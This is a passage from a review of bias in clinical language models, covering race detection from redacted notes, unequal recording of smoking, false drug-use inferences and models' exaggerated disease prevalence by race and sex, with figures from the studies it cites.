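The recall gap between men and women was significant in 13 tasks, and eight of these gaps favored men. For Hispanic patients the gap was significant in seven tasks, and in all seven the model missed a larger share of sick patients than it did in the comparison group. Black patients had significant gaps in five tasks and were at a disadvantage in four of them. Seven gaps by language were significant, and five of these favored patients who did not speak English. After a correction for multiple tests, 6 of the 13 gender gaps remained significant, as did 2 of the 5 gaps for Black patients,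 1 of the 7 language gaps and all 7 gaps for Hispanic patients.

Insurance had by far the largest effect. Patients on Medicare had a significant recall gap in 33 tasks, and 85% of these gaps were in their favor. This probably reflects age more than anything clinicians wrote about them. Older people have more disease, so a classifier with a single cut-off for everyone flags them more often. That catches more of the sick but raises more false alarms among the healthy, and Medicare patients did have worse specificity in nearly all of the 48 tasks where that gap was significant. Hispanic patients had the reverse pattern, with more missed diagnoses and fewer false alarms.

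These gaps are a reason to check a model before using it, but they are weak evidence that biased wording caused the harm. Zhang and colleagues say they did not try to separate the effects of unbalanced data, poor data and social bias. They also had no comparison model trained on text without the biased wording, which they would need to isolate its effect.

### Guessing race from redacted notes

One precaution is to delete every mention of race before training. *Write It Like You See It* tested this on nursing notes about 28,032 patients in MIMIC-III and 29,807 at Columbia University Medical Center in New York. The researchers deleted words such as "African-American", "Black", "Caucasian" and "White". At Columbia, they also deleted neighborhoods and other place names that hinted at race. They then trained models to tell Black patients from white ones. The best model used only counts of individual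 words across all of a patient's notes.

The model reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. An AUC of 0.83 means that in about 83 of every 100 random pairs of one Black and one white patient, the model gave the Black patient the higher probability of being Black. This is different from labeling 83% of patients correctly. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1.0.

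Some of the words that indicated a patient's race were medical. "Sickle", "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension) were associated with Black patients, and "hypothyroidism" with white ones. Others concerned religion or background, such as "baptist", "kosher" and "russian". Among the strongest signs of a white patient were "reddened", "pale", "bruising" and "ecchymotic" (bruised). Nurses should look for these signs in everyone, but redness and bruising are harder to see on dark skin. This difference in the notes may therefore reflect missed care, although the researchers say that their analysis cannot establish this.

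A few of the clues to a patient's race were in how nurses described people. In the Boston data, notes mentioned a "husband" for 64% of married white women and 50% of married Black women. "Very difficult" appeared in notes about 4.9% of Black patients and 3.9% of white patients, and at Columbia "demanding" appeared in notes about 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients. "Difficult" is not always a criticism, since a "difficult stick" is a patient whose veins are hard to find with a needle. In one test, the researchers added "Loving and caring, independent with cares" to a note about a Black patient's family, and their fine-tuned SciBERT changed its guess from Black to white.

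Deleting more words helped only somewhat. The AUC in Boston fell from 0.83 to 0.76 without the common skin words, and was still 0.73 without the 25 most revealing words for each race. The remaining clues are spread thinly across the vocabulary, so a longer list of banned words would be unlikely to remove them all.

The researchers also asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from ten redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. *Write It Like You See It* concludes that human reviewers could not tell if a model was relying on race. The experiment shows that physicians find the task hard, but not that the model would do better on the same notes. The researchers deliberately chose four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model did no better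 than chance on these ten either. The physicians also saw one note per patient, while the best model had all of each patient's notes and had learned from thousands of labeled examples.

Later work supports the main finding. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, removed the identifiers listed in American privacy law from 222,949 notes at a New York hospital and fine-tuned a BERT model to predict facts about the patients. It identified the patient's borough with an AUC of 0.78, close to the 0.83 it reached with the identifiers left in. It also predicted better than chance whether patients lived in a richer or poorer area and whether their insurance was public or private. It identified sex with over 99.7% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the law does not require removing pronouns such as "she". The study did not test race. *Machine learning data sources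 in pediatric sleep research* reports an average AUC of 0.72 for predicting race or ethnicity from only the sleep-related keywords in children's notes.

Models can also detect race from data other than text, including chest X-rays (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*) and vital signs (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025, *Bias in vital signs?*).

### From hidden race to biased treatment

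A model can detect race without using it in its predictions. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* examined a model that reads pathology reports to identify where a cancer started. The features it relied on barely overlapped with those that predicted race, and removing the shared features changed its accuracy for the three largest racial groups by at most 1.1 percentage points. Pathology reports describe tissue, so they leave less room for opinions about the patient than nursing notes do. The task matters too, because the site of a cancer does not depend on how clinicians treated the patient.

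Treatment decisions depend on clinicians, and *Write It Like You See It* used a simulation to measure how much of an unfair treatment gap a model learns from redacted notes. The researchers took the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults from MIMIC-III and randomly assigned half of these patients an invented condition that called for treatment. They then assigned the treatment unfairly. At a bias of 10 percentage points, for example, 80% of eligible white patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received it. They trained a simple model to predict who should be treated, using the redacted notes and whether each patient had the condition.

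A 10-point bias in the training data produced a gap of about 3 points between the model's recommendations for Black and white patients, and a 30-point bias produced a gap of nearly 10. About a third of the bias passed through the redacted notes, and the rest was lost because the model could infer race only imperfectly from them. A model that infers race better would probably pass on more. The exact fraction can't be assumed to hold in real hospitals, because the researchers used a simple word-counting model and invented both the condition and the treatment decisions, so the notes contained no medical reasons for treating one patient and not another.

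In *Echoes of Biases*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence that stigmatizing language plays a part. They trained a model on MIMIC-III notes to predict which intensive care patients would die. Identifying a patient as Black lowered the predicted probability of death by 15.97%, while identifying the patient as Caucasian had almost no effect. An underestimate could be dangerous if doctors used the prediction to decide who needed attention. When they removed stigmatizing words, the racial difference almost disappeared, which suggests that the model had learned to use race and those words in combination. However, their list of stigmatizing words included "narcotics", "compliant" and "adherent", so they also deleted medical facts and even praise, which may account for some of the effect.

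### Training the model to forget

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove information about the patient's gender during pretraining with adversarial debiasing. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the vector that BERT uses to summarize a passage. The training procedure reverses the adversary's learning signal before passing it back to BERT, so BERT changes in ways that make gender harder to predict while it continues learning to predict words. If the method works, the vectors keep the clinical information but no longer reveal the patient's gender.

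The debiased model predicted diseases about as well as the original, but it was not much fairer. The number of tasks with a significant recall gap between men and women fell from 13 to 9, while the number with a significant parity gap stayed at 25 and the number with a significant specificity gap stayed at 20. The adversary used in training failed to detect gender in the debiased vectors, but a new classifier trained on them still identified it with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 before debiasing. When the researchers applied the method to ethnicity, the number of significant recall gaps between Black patients and others rose from 5 to 7, although 5 of the 7 now favored Black patients.

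Zhang and colleagues suspect that the adversary was too weak for a model as large as BERT, and that a strong enough one would be impractical to train. They also question the goal of removing every trace of the patient's group from a model's output. A model that achieved this would flag every group equally often, which is wrong for any disease that is more common in one group. They suggest using the adversary during fine-tuning instead, when the training data record who was actually sick and developers can aim for equal recall across groups.

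## What happens when some patients are asked about smoking more than others?

When clinicians ask one group of patients about smoking more often than another, their notes misrepresent how many people in each group smoke. A model trained on those notes may underestimate or overestimate smoking in the group that clinicians ask less often, depending on why they didn't ask. American studies disagree about which patients are asked less often. There is good evidence that language models wrongly infer drug use from notes about people who smoke or drink, but no one seems to have traced such an error to unequal questioning.

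### Whose smoking clinicians record

Okuyemi, Harris and colleagues (2001), in *Documentation of smoking*, asked 304 clinic patients whether they smoked and then checked their charts. The odds that providers had documented smoking were 4.6 times as high for men as for women (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 9.5), and providers also documented it more often for middle-aged patients. At that ratio, if providers had documented smoking for half of the women, they would have documented it for about 82% of the men. The sample is small, but even an odds ratio of 2.2 would be a large difference.

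A much larger study, Jamal, Dube and King's (2015) *Tobacco Use Screening and Counseling During Hospital Outpatient Visits Among US Adults*, found almost no difference between the sexes. In a national sample of 148,727 visits from 2005 to 2010, staff recorded tobacco-use status at 62.2% of men's visits and 63.4% of women's. The rates varied more by ethnicity, from 55.4% of visits by Hispanic patients to 61.2% by Black patients and 65.1% by white patients. Jamal and colleagues suggest that language and cultural barriers may explain the lower Hispanic figure. They did not adjust these rates for the type of clinic, and general medicine clinics recorded tobacco-use status more often than surgical ones, so part of the gap may reflect where patients went for care.

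More recent data show a gap in the other direction. Bailey, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Tobacco Use Assessment and Cessation Medication Orders Among Primary Care Patients*, studied 1,016,391 patients of American community clinics between 2020 and 2022. After adjusting for age, number of visits, insurance, illness and other factors, they found that staff had assessed tobacco use slightly more often in Spanish-speaking Hispanic patients than in white patients (2.2 percentage points more for men and 1.7 for women). For English-speaking Hispanic men the difference was only 0.4 points. They had expected the opposite, and they cite an earlier study of older adults at community clinics in which staff assessed Spanish speakers less often. The direction of the gap seems to depend on the place, the period and the patients' ages, so a model's developers can't assume it from the literature.

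A model would learn from the unadjusted rates, though, which were lower for English-speaking Hispanic men (73.2%) than for white men (78.6%). Asking also did not lead to equal treatment. Among tobacco users, 12.7% of Spanish-speaking Hispanic men had an order for a medication to help them quit, compared with 25.6% of white men. A model could learn that gap even from records in which staff had asked everyone about smoking.

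These studies show what staff recorded, which may differ from what they asked. Le Boudec, Potarca and colleagues (2026), in *Gender bias in the clinical reasoning steps of medical students*, observed both. They had 105 Swiss medical students each examine an actor playing a 57-year-old smoker who was losing weight. Male and female actors used the same script. Students asked men and women about smoking equally often, but 74.0% of those who saw a man asked about alcohol, compared with 54.6% of those who saw a woman.

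The students then presented the case to an examiner. Female students mentioned active smoking in every presentation about a man but in only 81.2% of those about a woman, even though the final diagnosis was lung cancer. That is apparently 26 of 32 students, and Le Boudec and colleagues compared many items, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, some information about smoking is lost between the conversation with the patient and the record.

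### What a blank means

Suppose that two groups of 100 patients each contain 30 smokers, that patients answer honestly, and that clinicians write down every answer. Clinicians ask 90 people in group A, chosen at random. In group B they ask only 60, and the table shows two ways they might choose them. They might again pick at random, or they might ask on suspicion, because of a cough or stained fingers, and so include every smoker. (All the figures are invented.)

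| | Group A, 90 asked at random | Group B, 60 asked at random | Group B, 60 asked on suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as smokers | 27 | 18 | 30 |
| Recorded as non-smokers | 63 | 42 | 30 |
| Nothing recorded | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Smokers among those with nothing recorded | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Smoking rate if a blank counts as "no" | 27% | 18% | 30% |
| Smoking rate if blanks are left out | 30% | 30% | 50% |

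The true smoking rate is 30% in every column. If clinicians asked patients at random, counting blanks as "no" makes group B's rate look much lower than group A's, while leaving the blanks out gives the correct rate. If clinicians asked only when they suspected a patient smoked, counting blanks as "no" is correct for group B, and leaving them out makes its patients look far more likely to smoke than they are.

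A model can make either mistake, depending on how it learns. Developers who train a classifier to predict smoking often treat a missing entry as a "no". If patients were questioned at random, such a classifier would learn a rate of 18% for group B. A language model trained to predict words learns about smoking mainly from sentences that mention it, which is closer to ignoring missing entries. If patients were questioned on suspicion, it would learn that half of group B smokes. Asked to complete the record of one of the 40 group B patients with no smoking entry, it might write "smoker" half the time, although none of them smokes.

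The underestimate could also do harm. Suppose a hospital used data like the classifier's to choose patients for lung cancer screening. With random questioning, the hospital would overlook 12 of the 30 smokers in group B and 3 of the 30 in group A.

In general, let s be the share of a group that smokes, a₁ the share of its smokers whom clinicians ask, and a₀ the share of its non-smokers whom they ask. The two estimates are then:

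blanks count as "no": a₁s

blanks left out: a₁s / (a₁s + a₀(1 − s))

The upper formula gives the true rate only if clinicians ask every smoker (a₁ = 1), and the lower one only if they ask smokers and non-smokers equally often (a₁ = a₀). The notes are not enough to determine which condition holds, because there are three unknowns and the notes supply only two numbers, the shares of patients recorded as smokers and as non-smokers. More notes of the same kind don't help. Someone has to find out independently who smokes, as Okuyemi and colleagues did by asking the patients.

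The results suggest that a blank smoking status is often closer to a "no" than to a random omission. Providers had 8.1 times the odds of recording smoking status for patients who smoked. At that ratio, if they recorded it for half of the non-smokers, they would record it for about 89% of the smokers. Providers either asked the patients they suspected of smoking, or asked widely and wrote the answer down mainly when it was "yes", and the charts would look the same in both cases.

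In the national outpatient data, counting blanks as "no" would make the relative gap in tobacco use between Hispanic and white patients look larger. Among visits with a recorded answer, tobacco users made 20.2% of visits by Hispanic patients and 26.1% of visits by white patients, so the Hispanic rate was about a quarter lower. If blanks counted as "no", the rates would be 11.2% and 17.0%, and the Hispanic rate would look about a third lower. Jamal and colleagues avoided this error because the survey form had a separate box for "unknown", but a discharge summary that doesn't mention smoking has no such box.

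### Inferring drug use from smoking and drinking

A model can also fill a gap in a note with a guess based on something else in the note. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this on the social history sections of MIMIC-III notes, using human annotators' labels of what each note said. They asked language models whether each patient used drugs currently, had used them in the past, or neither. "None" and "unknown" formed a single category, which is reasonable for a model that only has to report what a note contains, but anyone who later used its output to measure drug use would count missing information as "no".

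The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of notes with no recorded drug use in which the model reported some. Llama-3.1-70B, a general model from Meta, had a false positive rate of 61.1% when the note recorded current or past smoking and 29.8% when it did not. For alcohol, the rates were 66.2% and 28.8%. People who smoke or drink may well be more likely to use drugs, but for this task the link is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps prediction in the training data but is not evidence that a particular patient's note reports drug use. A wrong entry could carry over into the patient's later records and add to the suspicion that stigmatizing wording already creates.

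Sakib and colleagues tested whether the words themselves misled the model by deleting mentions of alcohol or of smoking. Deleting the alcohol mentions lowered the false positive rate for drinkers from 66.2% to 55.2%, but the rate for non-drinkers also fell, to 25.2%, so the gap only shrank from 37 points to 30. Deleting the smoking mentions hardly changed the gap between smokers and non-smokers (from 31 points to 30). Sakib and colleagues say the deletions confirm that the mentions cause the errors, but that seems right for only a small part of the gap. They removed one substance at a time, so a drinker's note could still mention smoking, and notes about drinkers may also describe drug use less clearly.

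Unequal recording of smoking could contribute only slightly to the false drug entries. Deleting the smoking mentions lowered the false positive rate for smokers by about 4 points. If clinicians recorded smoking for 27% of one group and 18% of another, as in the invented example, the extra mentions would raise the first group's false positive rate by only about 0.4 points. Wrong smoking status is probably the more serious risk from unequal questioning.

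### Men, women and false drug use

Llama-70B made these mistakes more often for men. Among drinkers with no recorded drug use, it wrongly reported drug use for 71.2% of men and 53.7% of women. Among smokers, the rates were 66.7% for men and 50.9% for women. Among non-drinkers, they were almost equal (28.4% and 29.1%).

Sakib and colleagues conclude that the model inappropriately uses the patient's gender. But they did not run a demographic swap test, so they compared different notes about different people, and the men's notes may have described heavier drinking or been harder to interpret. The percentages imply that only 41 of the drinkers were women, so the estimate of the gap is imprecise. Another general model, Qwen-72B, made more errors for women than for men among drinkers (68.3% against 60.6%) but fewer among smokers. The finding of bias against men therefore applies to the Llama models,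 and showing that gender causes it would require a swap test.

Qwen is an exception in another way. When given three worked examples, it wrongly reported drug use about equally often for smokers (53.1% of notes) and non-smokers (53.2%).

### What reduced the errors

Sakib and colleagues tried four prompt changes on Llama-70B and fine-tuned the smaller Llama-8B on labeled MIMIC notes. The table gives the false positive rates.

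| Model and method | Drinkers | Non-drinkers | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 29.8% |
| Llama-70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.4% | 18.0% |
| Llama-70B, up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 30.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama-70B, warning | 40.7% | 5.4% | 29.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama-70B, step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 25.9% | 10.7% |
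| Llama-8B, before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% | 74.1% | 33.7% |
| Llama-8B, after fine-tuning | 32.4% | 12.2% | 36.4% | 7.3% |

The warning told the model to judge each behavior separately and report only what the note stated. Asking the model to explain its reasoning step by step before answering worked best for Llama-70B. This halved the false positives for drinkers compared with plain instructions, but some of that improvement came from worked examples that the prompt also included. Compared with three examples alone, it lowered the false positive rate for drinkers from 48.3% to 33.8%.

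Every method reduced the errors, but most did little to narrow the gap between drinkers and non-drinkers. That gap was 37 points with plain instructions and, disappointingly, still 35 when the model was warned not to infer one behavior from another. Only step-by-step reasoning narrowed it much, to 27 points. The gap for smoking fell more, from 31 points to between 10 and 18.

Fine-tuning more than halved the smaller model's errors for drinkers and smokers, but the model still wrongly reported drug use for 36.5% of the male drinkers and 22.0% of the female ones. The training examples came with human labels stating what each note recorded, which directly trained the model not to guess. Ordinary pretraining on notes lacks those labels, so the improvement doesn't show that exposure to hospital notes alone cures the bias. Medical training without the labels did not visibly reduce errors. Llama3-Med42-70B,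 a medically adapted model, had a false positive rate of 66.9% for drinkers when given three examples, compared with 48.3% for the general Llama-70B.

Sakib and colleagues report only false positives, which weakens all of these results. A model that answered "none" for every patient would have a false positive rate of 0%. The warning and the extra examples may have helped the models interpret the text more accurately, or they may just have made the models report drug use less often, even when it was real. A hospital would need to know how many true cases each method missed before adopting it.

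### Drug histories that no one supplied

Models can also add drug use to a record when they write one from scratch. In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) had two small general models write fictional British psychiatric records, such as assessments and referral letters, from 12,960 patient descriptions. The descriptions covered every combination of age, sex, sexuality, ethnicity, diagnosis, medication, risk and treatment history, and none mentioned drug use. They came in sets of three that differed only in ethnicity ("White British", "Afro-Caribbean" or "Afro-Caribbean, first generation"), so the study was a large demographic swap test.

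Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) mentioned marijuana 25 times in the records of White British patients and 1,189 times in those of Afro-Caribbean patients. Each description had one version for White British patients and two for Afro-Caribbean patients, so the model mentioned marijuana about 24 times as often per version for Afro-Caribbean patients. It mentioned cocaine 259 times for White British patients and 1,857 times for Afro-Caribbean patients, or 3.6 times as often per version. The other model, Mistral, mentioned marijuana 26 and 77 times respectively, or 1.5 times as often per version.

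The Llama result is strong evidence of bias, because only ethnicity could explain a difference of that size between otherwise identical patients. It is less clear how many records the bias affected. There were 17,280 documents for each ethnicity, so the word "marijuana" can have appeared in at most about 3.5% of the Afro-Caribbean ones. The study counted words, so a sentence saying that the patient does not use marijuana would also add to the total. Llama used "cannabis" more than three times as often as "marijuana" across all the records, but Sharoff and colleagues do not report its use by ethnicity.

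They doubt that the models were trained on real patient records, and attribute the difference to social stereotypes in other text. The finding is therefore evidence that a general model can make its own assumptions about drug use when a record doesn't mention it, but not evidence of what a model learns from hospital notes. If hospitals used such a model to draft notes, and developers trained later models on those notes, the invented drug use could become training data.

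Some models also associate smoking with men. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) removed the words that revealed gender from the social histories of 958 French hospital patients, then asked nine models to guess each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), where 4 meant uncertain. Tobacco and alcohol use were associated with male guesses in several models, with odds ratios from 1.02 (negligible) to 3.19. The three medically adapted models leaned slightly more toward one gender than the general models they came from.

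An association between smoking and men can be statistically accurate. At American outpatient visits where tobacco use was recorded, 31.1% of the men and 22.8% of the women used tobacco. But a model could use the association to guess a patient's smoking status when none is recorded, and so miss more women who smoke. Ngo and colleagues did not test for this, because they only had the models guess gender from habits.

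### Do models ask different patients different questions?

A chatbot that interviews patients could fail to ask some of them about smoking, just as a clinician could. No published study seems to have tested directly whether language models ask one demographic group about smoking more often than another, so it is an inference that unequal clinical notes lead models to question patients unequally.

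The inference is plausible because developers already train interviewing models on hospital notes. In *Note2Chat*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) turned the notes of 4,972 MIMIC-IV patients into invented conversations between a doctor and a patient, and fine-tuned a model to play the doctor. They then used preference optimization on pairs of these conversations. A conversation scored higher if the model drew out more of the findings in the original note and ranked the correct diagnosis higher, and longer conversations lost points.

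Under this scoring, asking a question the original clinician never asked usually lowers the score, because the answer isn't in the note and the question makes the conversation longer. Suppose that drawing out a recorded smoking history adds 0.1 points and asking about smoking subtracts 0.075. (These figures are also invented.) Asking then raises the average score only if clinicians recorded smoking for more than 75% of similar patients. If they recorded it for 90% of group A and 60% of group B, and the model can tell the groups apart, the best strategy is to ask everyone in group A and no one in group B. A moderate difference in the notes would become a complete one in the model's questions. Training on whole conversations would probably not go so far, since it doesn't score each question separately. But Zhou and colleagues also developed a version that treats each turn as its own decision,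 with rewards based on the information gained and its relevance to the diagnosis, which could bring a model closer to this extreme.

The closest thing to a direct test is a study from China by Si, Meng and colleagues (2025), *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases*. Two trained people pretended to have asthma or unstable angina (chest pain from reduced blood flow to the heart) and consulted ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, 384 times. The researchers varied the patient's gender, age, wealth, insurance, place of residence and official urban or rural registration, and measured thoroughness by how much of a standard checklist of questions and tests the chatbot completed.

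ERNIE Bot completed 14.5% of the checklist on average, and the share did not differ significantly by any of these characteristics. It was 0.7 percentage points lower for men than for women (confidence interval 2.0 lower to 0.6 higher). This is mildly reassuring about gender, but when completion is this low for everyone, it can't be much lower for one group. The checklist mixed questions with laboratory tests, and Si and colleagues do not report smoking separately. The checklist result for wealth is almost no evidence about bias in questioning, because patients revealed their finances only just before the chatbot prescribed medication. After that, richer patients received 0.7 more medications on average.

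ERNIE Bot 3.5 is also an old model. In a smaller comparison, DeepSeek R1 completed 47.8% of the checklist and ChatGPT-4o 41.3%, while Chinese primary care doctors completed 26.1%. More thorough models may be less biased in which patients they question, but Si and colleagues ran only 40 consultations with each of these two models and did not compare patient groups.

Newer studies mostly vary how patients talk. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) simulated patients with five personalities and found that communication style can significantly change how urgent a model rates a case. This effect could disadvantage some demographic groups, since style may differ between them, but the study measured the models' assessments, not the questions they asked.

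*MedRoundsQA* (2026) comes closer to the design needed for a direct test. It has one language model interview another, which plays a patient and answers strictly from a fixed case report. The same medical facts appear in several versions that differ only in how the patient communicates, for example with low literacy or as a non-native speaker. Researchers could keep the communication style fixed, change the patient's stated race or sex, and count how often the interviewing model asks about smoking.

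## Do models exaggerate which groups have which diseases?

General language models often do. When asked to invent a patient with a particular disease, they tend to choose the race or sex that people associate with that disease far more often than real statistics justify. GPT-4 made 97% of its sarcoidosis patients Black, while the real American figure is about a third. Models released in 2025 did no better. But models don't always exaggerate. In a 2026 test on depression, the real racial gaps shrank or disappeared in the models' output. None of the models in these studies is known to have trained on hospital notes, so the results show what models learn from other text.

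### Separating exaggeration from real differences

To avoid counting real differences as bias, researchers usually compare two shares:

error = group's share of the invented patients − group's share of real patients

Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that mostly affects the lungs, is a useful example because its incidence differs widely by race. *Sarcoidosis Epidemiology*, a review, cites American data showing 17.8 new cases per 100,000 Black people, compared with 8.1 for white, 4.3 for Hispanic and 3.2 for Asian people. Figures in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) imply that 33.2% of American sarcoidosis patients are Black, well above the Black share of the population. A model that made a third of its sarcoidosis patients Black would match the real proportion.

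*Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) found that when GPT-4 was asked to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, it described a Black patient 966 times out of 1,000. In reality, 33.2% of patients with the disease are Black, so GPT-4 exaggerated their share by about 63 percentage points.

GPT-4 seems to have treated the group at highest risk as if it were the group that most patients belong to. There are roughly five white Americans for every Black American, so even at these rates there would be more new white patients than Black ones. A model that always chose the most common kind of patient would therefore make the patient white.

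### Counting diseases and groups in training text

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) tried to trace such errors to the training data. They searched the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text that developers use to train open models, for 89 diseases. They counted how often terms for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders appeared within 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each disease. Among the racial or ethnic groups, terms for white people appeared most often for 87 of the 89 diseases. Among the genders, terms for men appeared most often for 59.

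They took real prevalence from American health surveys, which covered 15 of the diseases. The table shows the survey results for diabetes and the ranking they obtained from Llama 3 70B.

| Diabetes | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Indigenous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions together in the Pile | 129,358 | 73,293 | 24,370 | 28,723 | 13,062 |
| Real cases per 10,000 people | 860 | 1,310 | 1,320 | 1,140 | 2,350 |
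| Rank in the Pile | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Real rank | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Rank in Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

To compare rankings they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of groups:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and random rankings average 0. Five groups make ten pairs. The Pile's ranking matches the real ranking on only one pair (Black above Asian), so τ = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Llama 3's ranking matches on two pairs, so τ = (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6.

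The mismatch between the Pile and the real rates arises partly from comparing counts of mentions with disease rates. Mentions should follow the number of patients, and white people are the largest group of American diabetes patients even though their rate is the lowest. With five white Americans for every Black American, the real rates would produce about 3.3 white patients for each Black patient. The Pile has only 1.8 white mentions for each Black mention, so it overrepresents Black patients with diabetes relative to white patients. The counts also include irrelevant phrases such as "white blood cells", because filtering them out would have taken too much computing.

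To measure the models' own associations, Chen and colleagues used ten template sentences, such as "[disease] patients are usually [group]", and ranked the groups by the average score a model gave them. Pythia and Mamba, two families of small models, were the most informative because their developers had trained them only on the Pile. Their rankings had almost no correlation with real prevalence. The rankings were usually somewhat closer to the Pile's counts, especially for gender, but the top racial group often differed. Agreement was no better for diseases that the Pile mentions more often. These results support only a weak link between the models' scores and the training data, although Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that the two align.

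General models did no better. Across all the versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen tested, the rank correlation (τ) between the models' ordering of groups and real prevalence averaged −0.06, with a high of 0.33. Llama 3 70B ranked Asian patients first for all 89 diseases in English, although they had the lowest real rate of the five groups for 11 of the 15 diseases with survey data.

When a model ranks one group first for every disease, the ranking probably reflects how readily it predicts that group's name in such a sentence. The ranking also changed with the language of the sentence. Llama 2 70B put Black patients first for all 89 diseases in Spanish, and white patients first for all 89 in French and Chinese. *Hurtful Words* had corrected for how readily a model predicts a word by dividing by the word's original probability, but *Cross-Care* ranks the scores without such a correction. Its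 results are good evidence that the models' probabilities do not follow real prevalence, but much weaker evidence of stereotypes about particular diseases.

### Before and after alignment

Chen and colleagues also compared models before and after several kinds of further training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. The table gives the English results, as the number of diseases for which each group came first.

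| Model | Training after pretraining | Black first | White first | Another group first | τ with real rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | None | 70 | 19 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | RLHF | 86 | 3 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Tulu 2 70B | Fine-tuning on conversations | 65 | 24 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Tulu 2 70B DPO | Preference optimization | 54 | 34 | 1 | −0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 51 | 38 | 0 | −0.20 |
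| Mistral 7B SFT | Fine-tuning on conversations | 2 | 87 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Zephyr 7B | Preference optimization | 6 | 83 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | None | 0 | 0 | 89 | −0.02 |
| Qwen1.5 7B chat | RLHF | 0 | 0 | 89 | 0.11 |

Alignment often changed which group a model ranked first but hardly brought the rankings closer to real disease prevalence. Mistral slightly favored Black patients before alignment and almost always favored white patients afterward. Qwen went from ranking Asian patients first most often (for 78 diseases) to ranking Indigenous patients first most often (for 84). Chen and colleagues write that every alignment method made Llama 2 less likely to rank Black patients first, but their figures show an increase from 70 to 86 diseases for the chat version.

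They also conclude that no method corrected the models, but the results for sex include a partial exception. The average τ for Llama 2 in English rose from −0.60 to 0.33 with RLHF, which implies that the model ordered men and women correctly for 10 of the 15 diseases instead of 3. A model that always ranked men first would get 9 right, so even 10 is unimpressive. In Chinese, the same training lowered the number of correct orderings from 8 to 3.

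None of this training was meant to teach disease rates, so the comparison can't show that training with that aim would fail. The models all date from before May 2024. The method also needs a model's raw scores, which most companies that sell chatbots don't provide. Newer studies have mostly asked models to write descriptions of patients instead.

### The patients that models invent

Zack and colleagues had GPT-4 describe patients with 18 conditions, running ten prompts 100 times each. For sarcoidosis, 84% of the patients were female and 81% were Black women. When GPT-4 stated the patient's sex, 97% of rheumatoid arthritis patients and 96% of multiple sclerosis patients were women, compared with about 74% and 76% in reality. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect the sexes about equally, it wrote disproportionately about men. It generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients,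 but overrepresented them for hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

Two changes to the prompt did not fix this. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group, the results hardly changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it wrote too many women and too many Black patients for every disease, whatever the real figures. (Other researchers have tried to reduce the skew by editing a model's internal activations.)

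GPT-4 also associated diseases with groups when diagnosing. Zack and colleagues gave it the case of a sexually active teenager with a sore throat, changing only the patient's race and sex. GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis, mononucleosis, first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest, it ranked gonorrhea of the throat first. But across the 19 cases they tested, it was not consistently more accurate for groups in which the disease is more common, so distorted estimates of prevalence probably explain only some of its errors.

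*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the patient-writing experiment with 36,000 vignettes from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with an error above 20 points for at least one race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
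| Conditions with an error above 20 points for sex | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median error for Black patients | +15 points | +44 points | +31 points |

The errors varied widely between conditions. For Black patients, they ranged from −12 to +75 points with o3-mini and from −21 to +81 with DeepSeek-R1. Both models overrepresented Black patients with sarcoidosis, lupus, pre-eclampsia and hypertension. They usually underrepresented Hispanic patients, with median errors of −14 points for o3-mini and −9 for DeepSeek-R1. The comparison with GPT-4 is only approximate because its figures come from the earlier study, whose prompts did not always specify an American population.

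Docking and colleagues read the reasoning behind 20 of DeepSeek-R1's vignettes and found that it justified choices with phrases such as "more prevalent in", without figures. This is consistent with the confusion between risk and share in the sarcoidosis example. They suggest that reasoning may even strengthen stereotypes by stating them explicitly, but 20 vignettes are too few to establish that.

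### Sex ratios in synthetic records

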